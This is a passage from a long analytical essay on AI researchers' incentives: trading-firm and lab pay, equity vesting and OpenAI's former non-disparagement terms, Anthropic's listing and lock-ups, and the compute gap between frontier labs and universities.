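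McMurray (2026), in *Pay for electronic trading graduates is soaring*, collected figures from anonymous industry sources on first-year packages offered to summer interns returning as full-time staff. The sources put Hudson River Trading at $1 million, Jane Street most often at $850,000, Jump Trading at about $750,000 on average, and IMC lowest at $500,000. The Hudson River figure includes a signing bonus of up to $400,000, so second-year pay might be closer to $600,000 unless other bonuses made up the difference. *Elite quant finance students are on $800k*, by Davies, cites a Bloomberg figure of up to $800,000 in the first year for PhDs in fields such as machine learning.

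The graduate with an offer from a lab would earn $340,000 to $425,000 there before equity. If she could get $800,000 from a trading firm, she would earn at least $375,000 more in the first year by refusing the lab, so her W, the pay she gives up by refusing, would be negative. The lab's equity might more than make up the difference, but it is much riskier than a cash bonus. Anyone who takes the lab job on those terms is betting on the stock or wants to do the work. Money is therefore a weaker excuse for joining a lab than it seems when lab pay is compared with a professor's salary.

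The labs have helped make trading firms a more attractive alternative. McMurray suggests that these firms are raising pay partly to stop companies like Anthropic from taking their best candidates. When labs offer a mathematician more, trading firms can raise their offers too, so the gap between the two may not widen.

K, the value of the compute and research she would lose, is harder for a trading firm to match, though some are trying. Davies describes firms that sponsor PhDs and build laboratories with "complete academic freedom". He adds that a surprising share of a quant's job has always been routine data work, such as checking datasets for the dates of bank holidays. Frontier labs can offer a part in what many researchers regard as a scientific revolution.

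Not every AI researcher can get such a job. Trading firms want exceptional mathematicians and prefer to find them early. Optiver fills about 70% of its graduate posts through internships and plans to fill all its junior posts that way, according to 红星新闻. Susquehanna pays interns up to $8,600 a week, according to Fore (2026) in *One Wall Street firm is paying its Gen Z interns*, so competition for internships is unsurprisingly fierce. A student who wants the option of choosing a trading firm over a lab has to prepare for it before she has a lab offer. Someone ten years into a career in language models may be able to move only to a lower rank, if at all.

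### Whether high pay buys loyalty

Meta's pay attracted recruits more easily than it kept them. In an August 2026 count cited by 虎嗅网, People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, found that Meta had hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over twelve months. Zeki found a better ratio, with three arrivals at Meta for every departure in 2025. The two counts cover different periods, Zeki's includes engineers, and both depend on what people make public about their jobs. Meta did worse than Anthropic in both counts, and Zeki found 22 arrivals at Anthropic for every departure.

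Meta was already retaining a smaller share of its recruits than rival labs before its spree, so its low retention doesn't show that high pay drives people away. A company that has trouble keeping people has more reason to offer very high pay. In June 2025, before the spree, Fortune (2025) published figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Meta had retained 64% of those hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic.

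Anthropic's ratio also makes the company look better than it should, because any fast-growing company has many more arrivals than departures. People in AI found that half of Anthropic's researchers had been there for less than about ten months, so most had hardly had time to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nine months for all staff.

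During Meta's hiring spree, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Meta was trying to buy something that could not be bought, "alignment with the mission" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cited a source who said Amodei was concerned about people joining Anthropic for the money. The Next Web reported that the engineer Gergely Orosz found this a strange complaint from a company that reportedly pays more than any other lab.

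Anthropic tries to screen for motive. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is reasonable, but the candidates who care most about money have the most reason to rehearse a good answer. The question has now been in the news, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

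People who leave one lab mostly go on doing similar work. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. These three direct competitors took 60% of the leavers, and some of the rest founded or joined other AI companies. Meta's willingness to replace forfeited equity helps to explain the pattern, since a university can't compensate researchers for what they lose by leaving. Pay on this scale seems to keep people in the field much more than at a particular firm. Individual departures are often harder to interpret. When *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) broke the news of his departure, it was unclear why he was going or whether he would continue in AI research.

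Some researchers also think their high pay will not last. They told Axios that they might lose their bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. A researcher who expects only three or four more years of such pay can't plan to refuse an offer now and return when the field is safer, because she would expect to lose most of the money she could ever make from her expertise.

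## How equity ties a researcher's wealth to staying

A researcher who leaves a lab keeps the salary she has already earned, but she can lose shares that the company promised her when she joined. If the company has done well since then, those shares may be worth many times their original value. This loss is E in the cost of refusal, and for many people at OpenAI and Anthropic it now exceeds several years' salary.

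### From grant to cash

Labs grant equity mainly as options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth roughly the difference between that price and the current one. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share for free. Employees receive both gradually and can turn them into cash only later.

| Stage | What happens | What someone who leaves at this stage loses |
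|---|---|---|
| Grant | The company promises options or RSUs, usually over four years | Everything |
| Cliff | Nothing vests for an initial period, traditionally a year | Everything, even on the last day |
| Vesting | A portion becomes hers every month or quarter | Whatever has not vested |
| Tender offer | Investors buy vested shares while the company is still private | Unvested equity, and sometimes the chance to sell |
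| Listing | The shares start trading on a stock exchange | Unvested equity, which now has a public price |
| Lock-up | Insiders may sell only some of their shares, or none | Unvested equity; the lock-up applies whether she stays or goes |
| Sale | She turns vested shares into cash | Unvested equity, but none of the cash |

Options can cost a researcher who leaves more than the table shows. She often has only about 90 days after leaving to buy the shares, and she may owe tax on the gain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives an average exercise price of $2.91 a share for Anthropic's outstanding options. At that price, 100,000 shares cost $291,000 before any tax. If the company is private, she may have to find that money without being able to sell any shares.

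Tender offers let some people turn their shares into cash sooner. Outlook Business's *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes one from early 2026, in which outside investors were to buy shares from current and former staff. Only people with at least a year at the company could take part, so anyone who had left before then had to keep waiting for cash.

### A $4 million grant

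Suppose a researcher joins with an equity grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. After one year, if the share price hasn't changed, she owns $1 million of it and would forfeit $3 million by leaving. If the share price has quadrupled, she owns $4 million and would forfeit $12 million.

| She leaves after | Shares halved | Shares unchanged | Shares quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.5 million | $3 million | $12 million |
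| 2 years | $1 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 3 years | $0.5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| 4 years | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The amount she forfeits is

E = G × g × (1 − t/T)

where G is the value of the grant when she joined, g is the number of times the share price has multiplied, t is how long she has stayed and T is the full vesting period. Her employer chooses G and T once. After that, g can raise the cost of leaving without any new decision by the employer, and even if nobody there is thinking about retention.

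Quadrupling is a plausible assumption. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $350 billion in the tender offer to $1.5 trillion at its listing in November 2026, although the value of each share rose by less because the company had issued new shares.

She would lose the $12 million if she moved to a university. Another lab might give her a new $4 million grant, of which $3 million would vest over the same three years, so moving there would cost her $9 million. Before the shares rose, the same move would have cost her nothing. Meta's practice of replacing forfeited equity would eliminate the $9 million loss.

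A researcher's unvested equity rarely falls to zero after four years, because companies commonly make further grants to people they want to keep. A researcher who plans to leave once everything has vested may always have more equity still to vest.

### Why OpenAI dropped its cliff

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. After adjusting for inflation, that was roughly seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, the year before it went public. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee received, but it is almost nine times the $171,000 that the graduate with two offers could earn at a university.

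The Journal also reported that month that OpenAI had ended its vesting cliff for new employees, after shortening it from twelve months to six in April. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff that the change should encourage new people to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any equity vested. Ending the cliff also made OpenAI's offers more attractive to recruits.

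The change is worth a lot to people who want to leave early. With a one-year cliff, a researcher with a four-year, $4 million grant who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, and staying one more month is worth $1 million to her. If the grant vests monthly from the start, she leaves with about $917,000, and the extra month is worth only about $83,000. With monthly vesting, Coxon would have kept a twelfth of a four-year grant when he left Anthropic after four months.

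A newcomer also risks less by declining a project, since being dismissed no longer wipes out all the equity she has earned so far. But turning down the job means giving up slightly more, because an offer with no cliff is a better offer. By removing the cliff, OpenAI made it easier to hire people with doubts and easier for them to leave once they had seen the work.

### When vested equity depended on silence

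Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave a company, but departing OpenAI staff risked losing all of theirs if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

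The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from tender offers. For someone who owns shares in a private company, exclusion can be almost as bad as losing the shares. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

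Under the agreements, employees risked their equity by speaking out, but not by leaving. An employee could sign, keep her shares and join a rival lab, and outsiders would not learn whether she had objected to anything. Whistleblower laws might have protected some disclosures, but a researcher deciding whether to sign could hardly count on them to cover a general warning about where the technology was heading. Nobody knows how many critics stayed silent because they had signed.

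Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but he expected to lose nearly everything when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence of how strongly he objected. It also shows how hard such a threat can be to maintain once people know about it. OpenAI still needed to recruit, and candidates who read that their vested shares may not really be theirs will value them less.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) estimates the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar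 IPO* applies the 10% limit only to vested holdings.

Under the prospectus, non-founder directors and officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell a total of up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Another 1.3 billion shares, including those of other holders, come out of lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow on the second full trading day after the annual results, and further shares are released over the next year.

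The $232 billion figure values the prospectus's 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion RSUs, as listed by EconoTimes, at the offer price of $83. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise all the options, and they would also owe tax. None of the RSUs had vested by 19 November. They were worth about $85 billion at that price, more than a third of the total and an average of $16 million per employee. An employee who resigned that day would have lost all of hers, although the press counted them as wealth that staff held. Some of the options may have been unvested too.

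Other estimates are higher because they use a later share price or count more people. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values the employees' awards at over $270 billion, using the first day's closing price of $97.17. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites a figure of about $433 billion from an analysis by Steve Rattner, which uses the same closing price but includes the seven founders, whose stakes account for roughly $160 billion of the total.

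These totals may include former employees, who can still hold vested options, so part of the $232 billion may belong to people outside the 5,300 the press divided it by. Unvested RSUs should belong almost entirely to people still working there. The total also leaves out shares that people already own outright. If the 315 million shares were 10% of what the eligible people could otherwise have sold, those people had about 3.15 billion, which is more than all the options and RSUs together. The average holding of current staff could therefore be above or below $44 million.

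The mean is also much higher than what a typical employee has. Hill, a private-markets investment firm, estimated that 598 non-founder employees had at least $100 million each, and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. About half the staff would then have less than $10 million, so the median would be near that figure, less than a quarter of the mean. Fore also cites CNBC's count of at least 400 employees in the $100 million group.

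Much of the difference in what employees' equity is worth comes from when they joined. According to EconoTimes, the investor Paul Kedrosky argued that newer employees hold stock at much higher prices than earlier hires. The Jerusalem Post gives rough estimates of more than $100 million each for the nearly 300 people hired in 2023, and $10 million to $35 million each for those hired in the last two years. Its sourcing is loose, but one would expect earlier hires to have gained more because they got their stock at lower prices.

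### Held in, or free to go

Unvested equity gives a researcher a reason to stay, while shares she can sell make it easier for her to leave. A successful listing has both effects, and which matters more depends largely on how long she has been at the company.

An early employee might have $20 million in vested shares and $10 million in unvested shares. Under Anthropic's rules, she could sell $2 million on the first day and $7 million after the annual results. Ignoring tax, $9 million invested at 4% earns $360,000 a year, more than the lowest base salary in Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer. She would still forfeit $10 million by leaving, so E is as large in dollars as before. But she no longer needs that money for a house or a pension, so a weaker objection to the work could outweigh it.

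A colleague who joined nine months ago with RSUs now worth $10 million has vested in less than a fifth of her grant. She could sell less than $190,000 on the first day and would forfeit about $8.1 million by leaving. The listing has made her unvested shares easier to value but has given her very little cash. If the median tenure is about nine months, as Kedrosky estimates, Anthropic has many more people like her than like the early employee.

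Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The option to quit*, studied ordinary companies that gave large option grants to employees throughout the firm. After a grant, fewer people left at first, but departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen. The grants seem to have delayed departures more than they prevented them. If lab equity works the same way, a researcher with moral doubts may well leave eventually, but only after several more years of work. That delay matters a great deal if dangerous systems arrive within those years.

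Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017), in *Going entrepreneurial?*, used US census records to follow employees of companies that went public. They found that going public led more employees to leave for start-ups, but not for established firms, and presented evidence that new wealth helped people take the risk. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. Those that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less influential patents. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside.

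None of these studies examined whether anyone left for moral reasons. The start-up result probably means that money lets people do what they already wanted to do. Some AI researchers would do safety work at a non-profit or go a long time without a job, but others would found another AI company. Those who compete with their old employer add to the work that a norm of refusal would be meant to limit.

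On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of departures. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether they would happen, because employees had been free to sell only a tenth of their stock, and anyone who wanted to cash out before resigning had a good reason to wait for the annual results.

### Owning a share of the company's reputation

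Staff who own shares also lose money if the public turns against their employer. Anthropic treats this as a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the other things that could hurt the business. Stigma that drove away customers or brought stricter regulation would probably lower the share price and reduce the savings of nearly all employees.

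An employee's paper wealth can change by large sums even in uneventful periods. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price five days after their debut, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the first day's close had lost almost $1.5 million on paper. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's December 2026 article "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...". Because of the lock-up, she could do little about either change.

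A researcher who publicly calls her own company dangerous is therefore arguing against her own financial interests and those of her colleagues. One person's warning will rarely move the share price of a trillion-dollar company, so the direct cost to her is small. The effect on her judgement may be larger, since most of her savings are at stake. Her colleagues have the same reason to dislike her argument and may show it. Leaving doesn't remove the conflict, because a former employee who is still subject to the lock-up still benefits from the company's good reputation.

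The shares also give an employee little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee stock that has votes only on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. A single share held by the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder questions. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can't outvote the founders, but she can argue internally, sell what the rules allow or leave.

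A falling share price makes refusal easier because it reduces the value of the unvested equity a researcher gives up by leaving. In the example of the $4 million grant, halving the share price cuts what the researcher forfeits by leaving after a year from $3 million to $1.5 million. Stigma strong enough to damage the business would therefore both raise S and lower E. Weaker stigma can fail to do either, since a company's shares may keep rising even when people disapprove of it.

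Anthropic already faces disapproval from people its staff know. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's acrimonious split with the AI safety movement that helped to create it, and criticism from old friends probably hurts more than criticism from strangers. Strangers also protested outside the Nasdaq on the day of the listing, calling for a freeze on AI, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The shares closed that afternoon 17% above the offer price, so the unvested RSUs that any employee would forfeit by leaving were worth 17% more than at the offer price.

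## Why frontier experiments can be run only inside a few companies

A researcher who gives up a lab's salary and shares may eventually earn the money back elsewhere, but almost no other employer can offer her the same compute (the specialised chips, and time on them, needed to train and run AI models). If she entered the field to train large models, this loss, which is part of K in the cost of refusal, may be the hardest to make up.

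### What compute does for a researcher

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute.

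The table assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, achieves in practice.

| Size of model | Training time on 4 chips | Training time on 1,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 21 hours | 5 minutes | $170 |
| 10 billion parameters | 87 days | 8 hours | $17,000 |
| 100 billion parameters | 24 years | 35 days | $1.7 million |

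These times are idealised, because large clusters lose some efficiency and four chips don't have enough memory to train the largest of these models. The most capable models also take far more compute than anything in the table.

A researcher with four chips can train about four 10-billion-parameter models a year. With 1,000 chips, she can start one in the morning and have the result by evening. Most research ideas fail, so being able to test hundreds of them instead of four is a big advantage.

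A researcher also needs compute to tell whether a result matters. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and some abilities and faults appear only in large models. Labs usually test an idea on models of several sizes to see whether the benefit persists as the models grow. The largest tests are the most informative and the most expensive, so a researcher with four chips may need a company to find out whether even an excellent idea works in large models.

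Much of a lab's compute goes to this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

### The size of the gap

The typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs (the chips most AI runs on) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more through the cloud. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for the Computing Community Consortium, cites these figures.

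Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts companies' overall computing advantage over universities at more than a thousand to one. It notes that Princeton announced the purchase of 300 H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The startup xAI was already training a model on a cluster of 100,000.

The gap has almost certainly grown since. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared large computers at more than 50 US institutions with those of national laboratories and companies. It estimated that capacity was growing by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, capacity after five years would be 2.3 times as large at universities, 6 times at national laboratories and 18 times in industry. The ratio of industry's capacity to universities'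 would double about every 20 months.

Even 78% may be too low for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s. Only part of that capacity is available for research, because the total includes chips that serve customers.

Most campus computers peak at between 0.1 and 10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), according to Shu and his co-authors. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1,742 petaflops on a standard test, at least 174 times as much. Chip counts give a better comparison with companies, because AI training uses less precise arithmetic than the standard tests and companies seldom enter their machines in those tests.

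Some universities are trying to catch up. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on 760 chips from the H100's generation, which should give it one of the most powerful AI computers at a North American university. One person using the whole machine could train the 10-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours. But campus machines are shared, so anyone who wants to use all of one has to persuade the other users to wait.

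Even a university that can afford current AI chips may have to replace its power supply and cooling before it can switch them on. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) explains that a rack of these chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts, while universities designed their data centres for racks drawing 5 to 15. The article, by a technology director at Marquette University, also describes faculty candidates asking about compute in job interviews. The director would naturally like universities to spend more on computing, but the candidates' question makes sense if compute is part of what they are being offered.

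Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, Stanford HAI reports. Companies and universities produced five together, and academia produced one alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42 models. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the list favours expensive systems and misses academic ideas that companies later used in their own models.

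Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. As well as losing access to chips, someone who leaves a lab can therefore no longer see how the best models are made, and her knowledge of training them soon goes out of date.

### $600,000 of AI a year

The median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, more than the top base salary in Anthropic's earlier advertisement for a research engineer.

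In the early 2020s, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computing research, capped its small computing grants at $600,000 for up to three years. A professor who matched the median OpenAI researcher would use up such a grant in one year, with nothing left to pay students. These grants are also hard to win. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals NSF funds, across all fields, fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year.

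In Allen and Taufer's analysis of 146 leading research universities, median annual spending on computing research was $14.9 million, enough to cover the AI use of about 25 median OpenAI researchers. In states that receive special NSF support because they have historically won little research money, the median was $6.1 million, enough for about 10.

Usage by OpenAI's heaviest users costs much more, up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At that rate, a working year would cost $5.75 million.

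The $600,000 figure is a snapshot and could soon look small. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), so it quadrupled in about three months at most. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports even faster growth in OpenAI researchers' use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Growth this fast can't continue for long, but the figure is very large even at October's level.

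The figure is an overstatement in other respects. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the AI costs it less than $600,000. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee useful work. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involved in running models for users. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its staff find its products worth using heavily.

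But the figure covers only researchers' use of AI agents, and training experimental models takes additional compute. Renting the compute to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the table once would cost $1.7 million, almost three times what the median researcher's agents cost in a year.

A researcher may count compute as part of her pay, but it is worth less to her than it costs, because she can't sell it or take it home, and her employer decides what she may use it for. If the graduate with two offers valued her AI use at a quarter of its list price, it would be worth $150,000 a year to her, nearly as much as the $169,000 gap between the lab's lowest salary and the university's. If she wanted to prove theorems, it might be worth almost nothing to her, unless an agent could help with the proofs.

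### The survey that doubted compute was the main constraint

The best evidence against treating compute as decisive comes from a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked US AI researchers what limited their work. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

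When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first. Respondents also reported abandoning or rejecting projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

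Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on their most compute-intensive projects. Academics were more likely to say their need for compute had outgrown their access to it, but they weren't significantly more worried about the next decade.

The survey is dated, since most respondents answered it in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fewer than one in fifty of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's sampling lists responded. The industry respondents included machine learning engineers at many kinds of companies, so people at frontier labs were probably a small part of the sample. The survey also counted an hour on an old university chip the same as an hour on a much faster new one.

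A bigger difficulty is that researchers adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent deliberately chose projects that didn't need more, saying "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas." Such a researcher can truthfully report no shortage without ever attempting a large experiment. Even so, 76% said they had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute.

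The general finding may still hold for most AI researchers, since many work on robots, medical images or small specialised models, and good colleagues and data are as valuable as ever. But the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, especially those in academia. Heavy users were also more likely to call compute an important reason for leaving academia. Gelles and her co-authors accepted that compute limited progress on large general-purpose models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Most people with frontier offers belong to that minority, so the general finding describes them less well.

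The choice between talent and compute has also become less clear since 2022. A professor whose budget doubled in 2022 would have needed to hire a programmer to get more code written, but now she could spend some of the money on agents instead. A lab that gives each researcher $600,000 of AI is providing something like a team of assistants. If agents keep improving, a shortage of compute will increasingly feel like a shortage of staff.

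### Research that needs no frontier cluster

A researcher who refuses a frontier job can still do a lot of research. How much of her career that research can support depends mainly on her skills.

| Field | What she needs | What she can't do without a lab | How much of a career it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Time, colleagues, perhaps some AI assistance | Check predictions on the largest models | All of it |
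| Work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | One to a few dozen chips | Repeat the original training, or study the newest closed models | Most or all of it, for someone who studies or adapts models |
| Evaluation, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave | Paid access to models, and some chips | See inside closed models, or test them before release without the developer's consent | Most of it |
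| Policy | Expertise and access to officials | Confirm what companies say about unreleased systems | All of it |

Open-weight models make the largest difference to what academics can study. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, so they fit on four 80-gigabyte H100s. The typical academic could use such a model to study how it represents ideas, why it makes mistakes or how easily someone can remove its safeguards, but she couldn't train it from scratch. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to become widely available within a year, so in many cases she would be studying capabilities that frontier models had about a year earlier.

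Work on small models can also produce results that matter for large ones. Stanford HAI's index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this largely by choosing and cleaning the training data carefully. This is good evidence that useful work on training doesn't require a frontier company's budget, although training a 32-billion-parameter model still takes far more than four chips.

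Pre-training specialists have the fewest alternatives. They know how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and how to predict how a large model will turn out, skills that a university can hardly use. They could retrain in evaluation or theory, but they would start behind people who had spent years in those fields. Their refusal would also do the most to slow frontier development. K is therefore largest for many of the researchers whom advocates of refusal most need to persuade, while a policy researcher can turn down a lab and lose little of it.

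### What governments provide

Governments could lower K by building large computers for researchers outside the frontier companies, much as they funded accelerators and reactors that physicists could use after 1945. The main US attempt is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. Its pilot supported about 900 teams and educators, from all 50 states, in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

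Early proposals for NAIRR called for $2.25 billion, more than 60 times the $35 million award. The award is for running the programme, and partners may contribute chips worth much more. Still, $35 million would cover a year's AI use for only 58 OpenAI researchers with median usage. The centre is still working out how the permanent resource will operate, so nobody yet knows how large an experiment it will support.

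An older NSF programme, ACCESS, allocates time on research computers across the country. Newcomers can get small amounts quickly, but large requests go through competitive review, which makes it hard to run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again the next day. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at leading research universities made up about 71% of the users of these national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. The current award for ACCESS is due to end in 2027.

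The US also has a few much larger public machines. The Texas centre's Horizon, due in 2025 or 2026, should have about ten times the performance of Frontera, which Shu and colleagues call the most powerful computer on a US campus. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has more than 37,000 AMD accelerators. Outside researchers can apply to use it, but they compete with people simulating the climate, fusion reactors and new materials. El Capitan is faster than Frontier but is mainly for simulating nuclear weapons.

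Other countries have built machines of similar or smaller size. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, and Europe's JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000. Together they have fewer than a third as many chips as xAI's cluster had in 2024, although each chip is somewhat more powerful. Scientists in many fields share both machines. Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI compute, about 1% of what Meta may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

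Technology companies also donate computing time. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives academics free use of a shared cluster of more than 1,000 of its own AI chips if they publish their findings. In late 2024 Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 of its Trainium chips for university laboratories and other researchers, far more than most public programmes can offer. But Google runs a frontier lab and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A researcher who turned down a frontier job on principle might still depend on the same companies for chips, and they could withdraw access at any time.

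For work on open-weight models, a modest public allocation of chips can make up for most of what a researcher loses by refusing a job at a frontier company. With 64 chips instead of four, she could train the 10-billion-parameter model in five and a half days rather than 87. The 100-billion-parameter model would still take about a year and a half.

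## How universities lose AI graduates and faculty

Universities are the most obvious alternative for a researcher who turns down a frontier lab, and they employ many of the people whose disapproval she would mind if she joined the lab. Over the past two decades, companies have hired a growing share of AI researchers, which makes universities less attractive and may also weaken that disapproval.

### Twenty years of pay records

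In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published AI papers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. This let them follow 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing. Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through their papers, so they tended to lose track of those who joined companies.

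In 2001, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry, and by 2019, 68% did. "Industry" here means every employer outside universities, including hospitals and banks as well as technology companies. The number of AI researchers at universities grew from about 3,800 at the start of the century to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew much faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Most of those who left were young. Among researchers under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. The 2021 rate for older researchers was 1.1%. At 6.6% a year, about half of a group of 30-year-olds would leave by 40. Some came back, but about 70% stayed in industry for the next five years.

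After 2017, the increase among young researchers came entirely from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was too young to count.

Pay rose most for the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, a researcher at the 99th percentile in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. At universities, pay at the same percentile rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million, though it was much smaller for most researchers.

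| Position among AI researchers | Industry | Universities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 | 1.5 |
| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 | 1.7 |
| Top 10%, 2021 | $517,000 | $186,000 | 2.8 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 | 4.9 |

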